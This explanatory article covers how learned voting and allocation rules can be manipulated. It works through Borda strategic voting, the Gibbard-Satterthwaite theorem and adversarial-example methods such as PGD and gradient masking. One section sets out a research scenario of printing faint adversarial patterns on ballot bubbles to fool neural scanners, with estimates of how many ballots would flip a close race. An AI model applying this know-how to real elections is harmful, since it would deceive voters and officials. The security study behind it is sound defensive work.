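# How learned voting and allocation rules can be gamed: adversarial examples and performative prediction

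## What it means to game a learned decision rule

A learned decision rule is a function, often a neural network, that a designer has fitted to data to turn people's reports into a decision. A report is whatever a person submits to the rule, such as a ballot, a bid, or personal details. The decision may be the winner of an election, the division of a resource, or the approval or denial of a loan. People who know or can guess how the rule responds can sometimes get a better result by submitting an untruthful report, which is called gaming, or manipulating, the rule.

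The problem is older than machine learning. A single voter can easily exploit the Borda count, a points system for elections named after Jean-Charles de Borda of eighteenth-century France. Procaccia (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, quotes Borda's defence of it: "My rule is intended for honest men!"

Anyone can work through Borda's rule on paper. The designer of a learned rule instead picks a family of functions with many adjustable numbers, a goal and a set of examples, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the function serves the goal well on the examples. The voting networks that Anil and Bao (2021) trained in *Learning to Elect* had roughly ten million such numbers each, and nobody can tell by reading them what happens when a voter moves a candidate from second place to fourth. An and Du (2026), in their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe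 this as a change in where a rule's good properties come from. For a rule written by hand, someone proves from the formula that it treats all voters alike, while the designer of a learned rule builds that property into the network, penalizes violations during training, or checks for it afterwards.

### How a voting rule or an auction gets learned

A profile is the collection of all participants' reports. Underlying these reports are utilities, numbers for how much each person values each outcome, which the rule normally doesn't receive. Social welfare summarises how well an outcome serves everyone, and which outcome ranks highest can depend on the summary chosen. Suppose three voters value candidate x at 9, 9 and 1, and candidate y at 6, 6 and 5. Candidate x has the higher sum of utilities, 19 to 17, but y has the higher product, 180 to 81, and the higher minimum (the worst-off voter's utility),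 5 to 1.

In Anil and Bao's training procedure, the computer draws utilities for an imaginary electorate from an assumed distribution and converts them into ranked ballots. It feeds the ballots to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs a predicted winner. A loss function measures how far this prediction is from a target winner, and the computer calculates the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with a new electorate.

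The target can come from an existing rule, which the network then learns to imitate. Anil and Bao's best networks agreed with Borda's rule in 99 per cent of test elections, but only in about 80 per cent with maximin, a rule that compares candidates by their worst head-to-head result. The target can also come from an "oracle", which uses the voters' utilities to pick the candidate with the highest welfare. The network has to approximate that choice from ballots alone, and this produces new rules. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) drops the oracle and makes the loss the negative of expected welfare, so that electing a nearly-best candidate is penalised less than electing a terrible one. In Anil and Bao's procedure, the computer derives every ballot from the utilities, so the network is trained only on honest ballots.

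Allocation works similarly, with payments added. An and Du describe networks that divide computing capacity among firms that need servers close to their customers. Each firm submits a bid. One part of the network sets how much of its request each firm receives, and another sets what it pays. A firm's utility is the value of its share minus its payment. Unless the payments are well chosen, a firm can gain by exaggerating its needs. If a rule splits 100 units in proportion to requests and two firms each need 60, honest requests get them 50 each. If one firm asks for 90 while the other still asks for 60, the first gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40.

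### One false ballot, worked by hand

Under Borda's rule with four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to the candidate in first place, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Suppose two voters prefer the candidates in the order b, a, c, d, and a third prefers a, b, c, d. If everyone votes honestly, b wins, but the third voter can change the winner to a by reporting a, c, d, b. Meir (2016), in *Manipulation and Strategic Voting*, and Procaccia both use this example for teaching.

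| Candidate | Points with honest ballots | Points after the misreport |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| b | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| c | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| d | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The third voter moves the main rival to the bottom of the ballot, below two candidates with no chance of winning. Candidate a then wins by 7 to 6 without gaining any points.

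To say how much the lie was worth we need utilities. Suppose the third voter values a at 1 and b at 0.8, while the other two value b at 1 and a at 0.5. The liar gains 0.2. Total utility falls from 2.8 to 2.0. The most a participant could gain by misreporting, while everyone else's reports stay fixed, is that participant's regret:

$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{r_i'} \; u_i\big(f(r_i', r_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

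Here $f$ is the rule, $r_i$ is participant $i$'s true report, $r_i'$ is any alternative report, $r_{-i}$ is everyone else's reports, and $u_i$ is $i$'s utility. The third voter's regret is exactly 0.2, because they cannot get a better result than electing a with any ballot. The other two have no regret, since they already get their favourite by voting honestly.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, list harms of strategic voting that do not depend on one bad result, in reply to people who see little wrong with it. A popular candidate can lose because voters expect that candidate to lose. Ballots stop recording what people think, so they become poor evidence for the next election, and well-informed voters gain power over the rest. Everyone also spends effort working out how to vote.

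### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Equivalently, every participant's regret is zero at every profile. Majority vote between two candidates is strategyproof because the only possible lie is a vote for the candidate one likes less. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in independent work from 1975, proved that this is rarely possible when three or more candidates can win. If voters may hold and submit any ranking, every rule that then picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance is either manipulable or dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their first choice among the possible winners.

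Procaccia sketches a proof for rules that treat all candidates alike, which is short for two voters and three candidates. Assume the rule is strategyproof. Two facts follow with a little work. A candidate cannot win if every voter ranks some other candidate higher. And a winner stays the winner when ballots change, as long as no voter moves another candidate from below the winner to above. Now let voter 1 report a, b, c and voter 2 report b, a, c. Candidate c cannot win, because both voters rank b higher, so suppose that a wins. Let voter 2 switch to b, c, a. Candidate c still cannot win, for the same reason. Nor can b, because then a voter with the true ranking b, a, c would gain by switching. So a wins even though voter 2 ranks a last. Voter 2 cannot rank a any lower, so by the second fact a wins whenever voter 1 ranks a first. Since the rule treats candidates alike, the same holds for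 b and c, and voter 1 is a dictator. If b had won at the start, the same steps would show that voter 2 is the dictator.

The conditions allow some exceptions. If the candidates are sites for a library along a street, and each voter prefers sites nearer home, then choosing the median of the voters' favourite sites is strategyproof. But this works only if voters' preferences actually follow that pattern. Conitzer and Walsh observe that rejecting ballots that don't fit the pattern just forces voters with other preferences to lie.

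Adding chance to a voting rule can make it strategyproof, but only in limited ways. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that assign each candidate a probability of winning. A voter manipulates such a rule by misreporting their ranking to raise their expected utility, and a strategyproof rule must prevent this for every set of utilities that fits the voter's true ranking. This requirement is strict because voters with the same ranking can prefer different lotteries. A voter with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for three candidates prefers the middle one for certain to a coin flip between the best and the worst, while a voter with utilities of 3, 1 and 0 prefers the coin flip. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules in which only one voter's ballot counts and rules in which only two candidates can win.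 For example, one can draw a ballot at random and elect its first choice, or draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. If the rule must also never elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other, only the random ballot and its variants with unequal odds remain. Gibbard called the examples "unattractive", which seems fair.

### Why training does not help, and what remains open

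A trained network is a function from profiles to winners, or to probabilities of winning. The theorems cover all such functions, however the designer found them. More data, a larger network or a better loss can replace one manipulable rule with another, which may be well worth doing, but under the stated conditions only a dictatorship or a lottery of the kind just described has zero regret. An and Du make this point for deterministic rules. Li and colleagues, who work mainly with scores, cite a similar theorem of Hylland's for rules that take scores instead of rankings. They also describe a simple lie. If the rule elects the candidate whose least happy voter is happiest, a voter can give the maximum score to one favourite and zero to everyone else, which disqualifies all the others.

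Auctions are different because bidders' preferences are restricted, since everybody would rather pay less, and because the rule can charge money. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which Meir describes, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss their presence causes the others. It is strategyproof as long as people value money in the simple additive way used above, so a learned auction could in principle have zero regret. But there is no particular reason to expect zero regret from a network trained only to raise revenue, so designers add a penalty on regret.

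For voting, the theorem guarantees only that some profile exists at which some lie pays. One would like to know how common such profiles are. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved a lower bound. If a rule with $n$ voters and $k \geq 3$ candidates differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of profiles, then a profile drawn uniformly at random is manipulable with probability at least

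$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}}$$

The bound shrinks only polynomially as elections grow, so manipulable profiles do not become exponentially rare. For small elections, the bound is too low to be useful. With three voters and four candidates, it is less than one in $10^{170}$, but only 13,824 profiles exist, so a single manipulable profile already gives a far higher fraction. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight. For plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, Meir puts the chance that a voter can manipulate an election with $n$ voters at about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or roughly one in ten with a hundred voters and one in a thousand with a million. Under most common rules, however, a coalition of somewhat more than $\sqrt{n}$ voters can decide almost any random election. None of these figures transfers directly to a learned rule used with real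 voters, because their preferences are nothing like uniformly random.

Finding a false ballot that works can also be difficult. Under Borda's rule, a voter can put their favourite first, then fill each next place with any candidate who can go there without tying or overtaking the favourite. In the example above, b cannot go second (8 points) or third (7 points, a tie), so this method produces a, c, d, b. It works because each candidate has a score that never drops when a voter moves that candidate up, and a trained network need not have any such score. A voter with access to the network and a good guess at the other ballots could still try all 24 possible ballots when there are four candidates, but ten candidates allow over 3.6 million.

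Computer scientists once hoped that this kind of difficulty would protect elections, but worst-case hardness is weak protection. Finding a successful lie is NP-hard under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, so no known method is fast in every case. Yet Conitzer and Walsh report experiments in which an algorithm often found such lies quickly, even with hundreds of candidates. That algorithm knew all the other votes. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 networks to cast profitable ballots in elections with 5 to 21 voters, giving each network only partial information of the kind a poll might provide. Borda's rule was still highly manipulable, while instant runoff was not, although a manipulator with full information could exploit it quite profitably. A theorem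 showing that both rules are manipulable does not capture this difference, which is probably what matters to someone choosing between two learned rules.

### Two frames for studying the problem

Research on adversarial examples holds the rule fixed and searches for damaging inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. The standard case is a photograph with alterations too faint to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. The search usually relies on gradients, as training does, but the attacker adjusts the input instead of the weights. Before searching, the researcher has to specify a threat model, which states who may change which inputs, by how much, with what knowledge and for what purpose. In the Borda example, the threat model is that one voter knows the other two ballots, can cast any ballot,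 and aims to elect a better candidate.

Performative prediction studies models whose use changes the data they then receive, so the population and the rule can respond to each other. Its basic tool is a function that maps the model in use to the resulting data. In the Borda example, the first two voters can also respond. If they expect the third voter's trick and answer with their own, both report b, c, d, a. Now b and c tie on 6 points, so c may win even though all three voters truly rank it third. A designer who fitted a new rule to these ballots would see c ranked second on every one and conclude that everybody likes c fairly well. An and Du describe a version of this loop in repeated auctions. The seller adjusts the auction based on past bids, and bidders can learn to exploit the adjustment, even without fully knowing how the seller makes it.

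Adversarial examples and performative prediction were both first studied in prediction problems, which usually have a true answer. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone alters the pixels, so the classifier's error is plain. Similarly, a loan applicant will or will not repay. A voting rule is meant to serve voters' preferences, so it has no true label to get wrong. When the third voter submits a, c, d, b, a is the correct Borda winner for the ballots received, and the fault shows only when we compare the outcome with utilities that the rule was not given. Even the oracle's targets in Anil and Bao's training are labels only because someone chose a welfare function.

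Showing that a lie benefits the voter who tells it therefore does not show that it lowers total utility. If the rankings stay the same, but the first two voters value b at 1 and a at 0.9, while the third values a at 1 and b at 0.2, the same false ballot gains the third voter 0.8 and raises total utility from 2.2 to 2.8.

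## How adversarial examples are built and how defences are tested

An image classifier has the true label that a voting rule lacks, which makes it the easiest place to see how a search for damaging inputs works. Suppose a network $f$ with fixed weights $\theta$ correctly gives an image $x$ the label $y$. To the network, the image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The attacker adds a list of small changes, $\delta$. One way to define the attacker's problem is to ask for the smallest change that flips the output:

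$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta;\theta) \neq y$$

Another is to set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change, usually called the budget, and ask for the largest loss within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)$$

Finding the smallest change that flips the label measures how far each image is from its nearest error, while a fixed budget only shows whether an attack succeeds within that budget. If the distance is 0.02, a perfect attacker succeeds at every budget above that and fails at every budget below it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can instead minimise the loss measured against that label. This is closer to how people game a decision rule, since they usually want a particular outcome rather than just any error.

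The symbol $\|\delta\|$ is a norm, which measures the size of the change $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\ell_1$ is the sum of all the changes regardless of sign, and $\ell_0$ counts how many numbers changed. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls limits on these norms "highly stylized". Malware researchers mostly used $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, while image researchers mostly used $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, and he attributes the difference more to convention than to analysis of what attackers can do. A voter who may cast any ballot faces no such limit.

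### Why tiny changes add up

By 2004, security researchers were studying how spammers evade filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported a similar weakness in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, and kept finding changes too faint for people to see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks they had trained separately. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation and a much faster way to make such images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In their best-known example, a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with over 99 per cent confidence.

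Their explanation needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Take 10,000 features with weights of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and let the attacker change each feature by 0.01. If the attacker raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one, each change adds $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ to the score, and together they add

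$$10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1.0$$

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$$

So knowing the right signs makes the same small changes a hundred times as effective. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of features, reaching a thousandfold with a million features. If the model approves loans for scores above zero, an applicant at $-0.8$ could get approval by changing every feature by an amount nobody would notice. Adding random noise to inputs is therefore a very poor test of a model's robustness.

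### Following the gradient

In the linear model, the right signs are just the signs of the weights. A deep network has no single weight per feature, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the same role near a given image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues runs the image through the network, computes the loss, works backwards to find how the loss would respond to each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

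$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta), y)\big)$$

Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, because an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others. If the network were linear, this one step would be the best possible attack.

Real networks curve, so the gradient at the starting image can be misleading a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the step as

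$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)};\theta), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest allowed value. They use a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the procedure is:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
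2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by 2 brightness levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that is now more than 8 levels from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat from step 2 until all ten steps are done.

PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one elsewhere, so attackers often run it several times from different random starts. Even then, the highest loss found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. PGD also needs inputs that vary continuously, and ranked ballots don't. For inputs like these, Vorobeychik points to local search, in which the attacker tries small edits and keeps the ones that help.

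An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and structure and can compute these gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time, which takes about 3,000 queries for a single gradient on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Square Attack works without estimating the gradient, by changing randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeping each change that brings the model closer to an error.

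Black-box attackers can also train a substitute model on similar data, run PGD on it, and submit the results to the real target. This works because altered images often fool separately trained networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found, though a transferred attack usually succeeds less often than a direct one. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives only partial protection.

### Adversarial training and its price

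The obvious defence is to train on altered images. A designer who generates a fixed stock of them once gets little from it, because the finished network has new weak points. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), put the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

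The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before, for each training image $x_i$, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

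The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how well this defence works on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an ordinary network has 94.78 per cent clean accuracy and 0.0 per cent robust accuracy. The network that Madry and colleagues trained has 87.14 per cent clean accuracy and 44.04 per cent robust accuracy.

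Papers on robust models rarely report how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this loss for the 186 models then on RobustBench. The fairest comparison is with ordinary models of the same architecture, though Bunzel could find published figures for only about half the models. On that comparison, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and was tested with a budget of only 4/255. Compared with the best ordinary model of any kind, the average gaps were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points, but these also reflect differences in architecture.

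Part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training seems to come from a shortage of data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports results for one network adversarially trained on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images. With real photographs alone, the network reached 77.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.9 per cent under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images to every real one, the figures were 94.4 and 73.8. Huang and colleagues describe a related problem, robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines late in training while the training loss keeps improving. They consider large sets of generated images the most effective remedy so far.

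### Why weak attacks make defences look strong

Measured robust accuracy depends on both the model and the attack. An attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the budget or because the attacker missed one, and the score is the same in both cases. The true robust accuracy is therefore equal to or lower than the measured figure.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that had no defences and were trained to decide whether a voter had filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. One network kept 100 per cent accuracy against a standard gradient attack even at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel to any value. This apparent robustness can't be real, because the attacker could draw a filled bubble over a blank one.

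PGD failed because of rounding. A network of this kind produces two raw scores and turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For one image the raw scores were 49.2 for "filled" and $-48.6$ for "blank". The probability of "blank" was then around $3 \times 10^{-43}$, and the computer's 32-bit arithmetic rounded the two probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. With the usual loss function, the gradient with respect to each raw score is the probability minus its correct value, here $1-1$ and $0-0$, so both gradients were zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient would have worked, but zero has no sign. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss based on the difference between the raw scores, the network's accuracy at 255/255 fell from 100 per cent to 0.

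Researchers call this gradient masking. More often it comes from something a designer has added to a model as a defence. Three entries on RobustBench consist of an adversarially trained network plus an extra component:

| Extra component | Network without it | With it, standard attack | With it, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
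| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition appeared to raise robust accuracy, but stronger attacks showed that it had lowered it. For the two MeanSparse entries, the stronger attack replaced the component's unhelpful gradient with a smooth approximation. For the third, the attacker ran PGD on the original network and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to the modified one.

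The standard attack in that table is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods: two versions of PGD that tune their own step size and use different losses, a method that looks for the smallest change that flips the model's output, and Square Attack, which works even when gradients are useless. AutoAttack is a good minimum, but a defence may happen to defeat these four methods, so a sound test also includes an attack designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench leaves out defences that rely on randomness or on extra optimisation when the model is in use, because adapted attacks so often break them.

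Two checks that take little effort can reveal a failing attack. Robust accuracy should collapse when the budget is unlimited, and it should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. In the ballot study, the standard attack left another version of the same network with 17 per cent accuracy at 4/255 and 65 per cent at 16/255, so the attack must have been failing. With the better loss, accuracy was zero at both budgets.

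Results at a single budget can also mislead, a point that *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) takes from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. At a budget of 8/255, one of the ballot readers, a network called VGG-16, read every bubble correctly, while another, a simple linear model, read half of them correctly. At 32/255, VGG-16 read 2 per cent correctly and the linear model still read half.

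The attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that gives every attack the same number of passes through a model and compares the changes each attack finds with the smallest found by any of them. The benchmark shows which attacks are poor, although even the best may be far from the true minimum. Designers of learned auctions face the same difficulty, since they underestimate regret if their search for profitable lies is weak.

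The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 is 73.71 per cent, with 93.68 per cent clean accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that model first. Wu and colleagues report higher figures for their largest network, 74.97 per cent robust and 95.76 per cent clean, which is slightly better on clean images than the undefended network on the leaderboard. Even with tens of millions of generated training images, the best models still misclassify about one small photograph in four under attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a projection that more data and larger models would raise robust accuracy to around 90 per cent and no further, partly because some of the altered images fool people as well.

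### Certificates

A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. A certificate is a proof, usually computed, that no allowed change can alter the output. In the linear model above, changing each feature by up to 0.01 can move the score by at most 1.0, so no such change can alter the output for an input with a score of 1.5.

For a deep network, the computer can carry ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, then calculates the range for each unit in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the image has a certificate. But the ranges grow too wide. Suppose two units both equal some quantity between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts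 one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the range calculation treats the units as if they could vary separately and gives $-0.2$ to $0.2$. Over many layers, this extra width can make the result useless even for a robust network.

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, avoids looking inside the network. The computer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all noisy copies, more than half, would get that label, then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

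$$\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the safe distance is about 0.58. The computer has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty, and each decision takes thousands of passes through the network.

Huang and colleagues say that certified defences are often slow to run or do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained models. RobustBench includes one small network that is certified robust on 32.24 per cent of test images. Under AutoAttack it classifies 32.64 per cent correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. However, its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73 per cent.

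### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability, and the answer affects what a designer should try. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to linearity, arguing that networks behave almost linearly near each image and that many tiny effects add up. This explains why single-step attacks succeed. But linearity can't be the full explanation, because linear models differ widely in how vulnerable they are. Mahmood and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model on two sets of bubble images. The model trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles made no errors at a budget of 32/255, while the one also trained on ambiguous marks misread every blank bubble at 4/255. Vulnerability depends on how far typical inputs lie from the boundary compared with how far the attacker can push them, and that depends on the training data.

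Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks pick up real patterns that people don't notice. They altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new network trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar patterns. The account also fits Huang and colleagues' observation that adversarial training makes image networks less sensitive to fine detail and more reliant on coarse structure.

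A third, geometrical explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, even rare errors can be close to almost all inputs. If inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of them, then at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, although a typical input is about 100 from the centre. A training method can beat this limit only by making fewer errors. But photographs are far from normally distributed, and adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to nearly 75 per cent without changing the number of dimensions.

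In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proposed a shortage of data as an explanation. They described a simple classification problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate rule, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust rule grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. The gains that Wu and colleagues got from generated images support this explanation. These accounts are compatible, and each is probably partly right, but only the one about data has so far led to large improvements.

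### Marks on printed ballots

Most American voters fill in bubbles on paper, and a scanner detects which bubbles are marked. Mahmood and colleagues studied what could go wrong if the scanner used a neural network to do this. In their scenario, an attacker breaks into a company that prints ballots and adds a faint pattern to one candidate's blank bubble. The bubble still looks empty to the voter, but the scanner counts it as a vote. The attacker could plausibly have white-box access, because US voting-system guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. None of the models in the study comes from a real voting machine.

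The six models ranged from a linear one with 2,001 adjustable numbers to a network with about 57 million, and all were trained on images of 40 by 50 pixels. The training set had 42,679 blank and filled bubbles and 423,703 artificial ambiguous marks. A real scanner has to handle ticks, crosses and stray pen marks, and models trained without ambiguous marks scored below 80 per cent when the test included them. However, training on the ambiguous marks also made most of the models easier to attack.

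On screen, a budget of 16/255 was enough to make all six models read every blank bubble as filled. Printing destroyed much of the pattern, because a laser printer imitates grey with tiny black dots. When 500 altered blank bubbles were printed and scanned, the linear model still misread all of them and a network called CaiT misread 86 per cent. Two other networks misread 16 and 4 per cent, and the last two misread none. The linear model also misread 15 per cent of the unaltered printed blank bubbles, so it was unfit for the job even without an attack.

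Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) extended the work to six types of attack in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They tried each attack at six budgets on four models with 1,000 images, for a total of 144,000 printed examples. The table gives the percentage of printed bubbles that each model read correctly at the budgets the team treated as invisible. Half the bubbles were blank and half filled, so a model that read every blank bubble as a vote and every filled one correctly would score near 50.

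| Model | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_0$ (one pixel) | $\ell_0$ with $\ell_\infty$ limit | $\ell_0$ adapted to local contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 55.2 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 97.2 | 100 | 70.8 | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6 | 100 | 97.1 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| CaiT | 99.4 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 100 | 91.9 | 96.3 |

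Several scores are higher with an attack than without one, so differences of two or three points are probably not meaningful. The difference between screen and paper results is much larger. The $\ell_2$ attack made ResNet-20 misread all 1,000 bubbles on screen but did no harm on paper. A designer who tested only on screen would have ranked both the attacks and the models wrongly.

It is less clear whether the patterns were invisible. Six election-security experts looked at printed samples and chose the highest level they considered undetectable, and the team used the most common answer across all four models. For CaiT, all six experts had chosen 4 or less for the $\ell_1$ attack, but the experiment used 20. The $\ell_2$ result for CaiT is better evidence because the experiment used 2, and four of the six experts had chosen 2 or higher.

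An attack like this can change the result only in a close race, and it works best where many voters leave the race blank. Mahmood and colleagues found that 21 of the 776 state legislative races in five contested states in 2020 had margins under 2 per cent. In Nevada, about 12 per cent of ballots left the legislative race blank. If B has 45 per cent, A has 43 and 12 per cent are blank, an attacker who alters A's bubble turns each blank ballot into a vote for A. A ballot for B appears to have two marks, and if officials discard it, B loses a vote. On average, each altered ballot shifts the margin by $0.12 + 0.45 = 0.57$ votes, so B's lead disappears once the attacker has altered $0.02 / 0.57$, or 3.5 per cent, of the ballots. Kamal and colleagues add the random variation in who votes and who gets an altered ballot. By their formula, the attacker must alter about 5 per cent of ballots, or 1,700,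 to have a 95 per cent chance of success in a race with 34,000 ballots, the Nevada average.

That assumes that every altered bubble works and that every double-marked ballot is lost. In practice the scanner should return a double-marked ballot, and the voter can ask for a new one. Mahmood and colleagues suppose that only 30 per cent of voters submit it anyway, and that only one altered bubble in ten works. If every ballot in the race carries the pattern, A still wins, by 44.2 per cent to 43.7. (Their own example starts from vote shares that, with the blanks, add up to 93 per cent, but the shift in the margin is almost the same.) A one-in-ten success rate means the classifier has 90 per cent robust accuracy, which would top any leaderboard for images but does not stop the attack from changing the winner here.

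All of this concerns how a machine reads a ballot, not the rule for counting votes. Mahmood and colleagues say explicitly that they do not study tabulation. A blank bubble has a true label, and someone other than the voter tampers with it. If officials check a sample of the paper ballots by hand, they will see blank bubbles where the machine recorded votes. The same check would find nothing wrong with the third voter's false ballot in the Borda example, because the machine read it as the voter marked it.

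## When a prediction changes the outcome it forecasts

A published forecast can change how people intend to vote, unlike a faint pattern on a ballot, which changes only what a scanner records. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work. He reasoned that if a forecast had enough authority and reach, people would act on it, and their actions would change the outcome.

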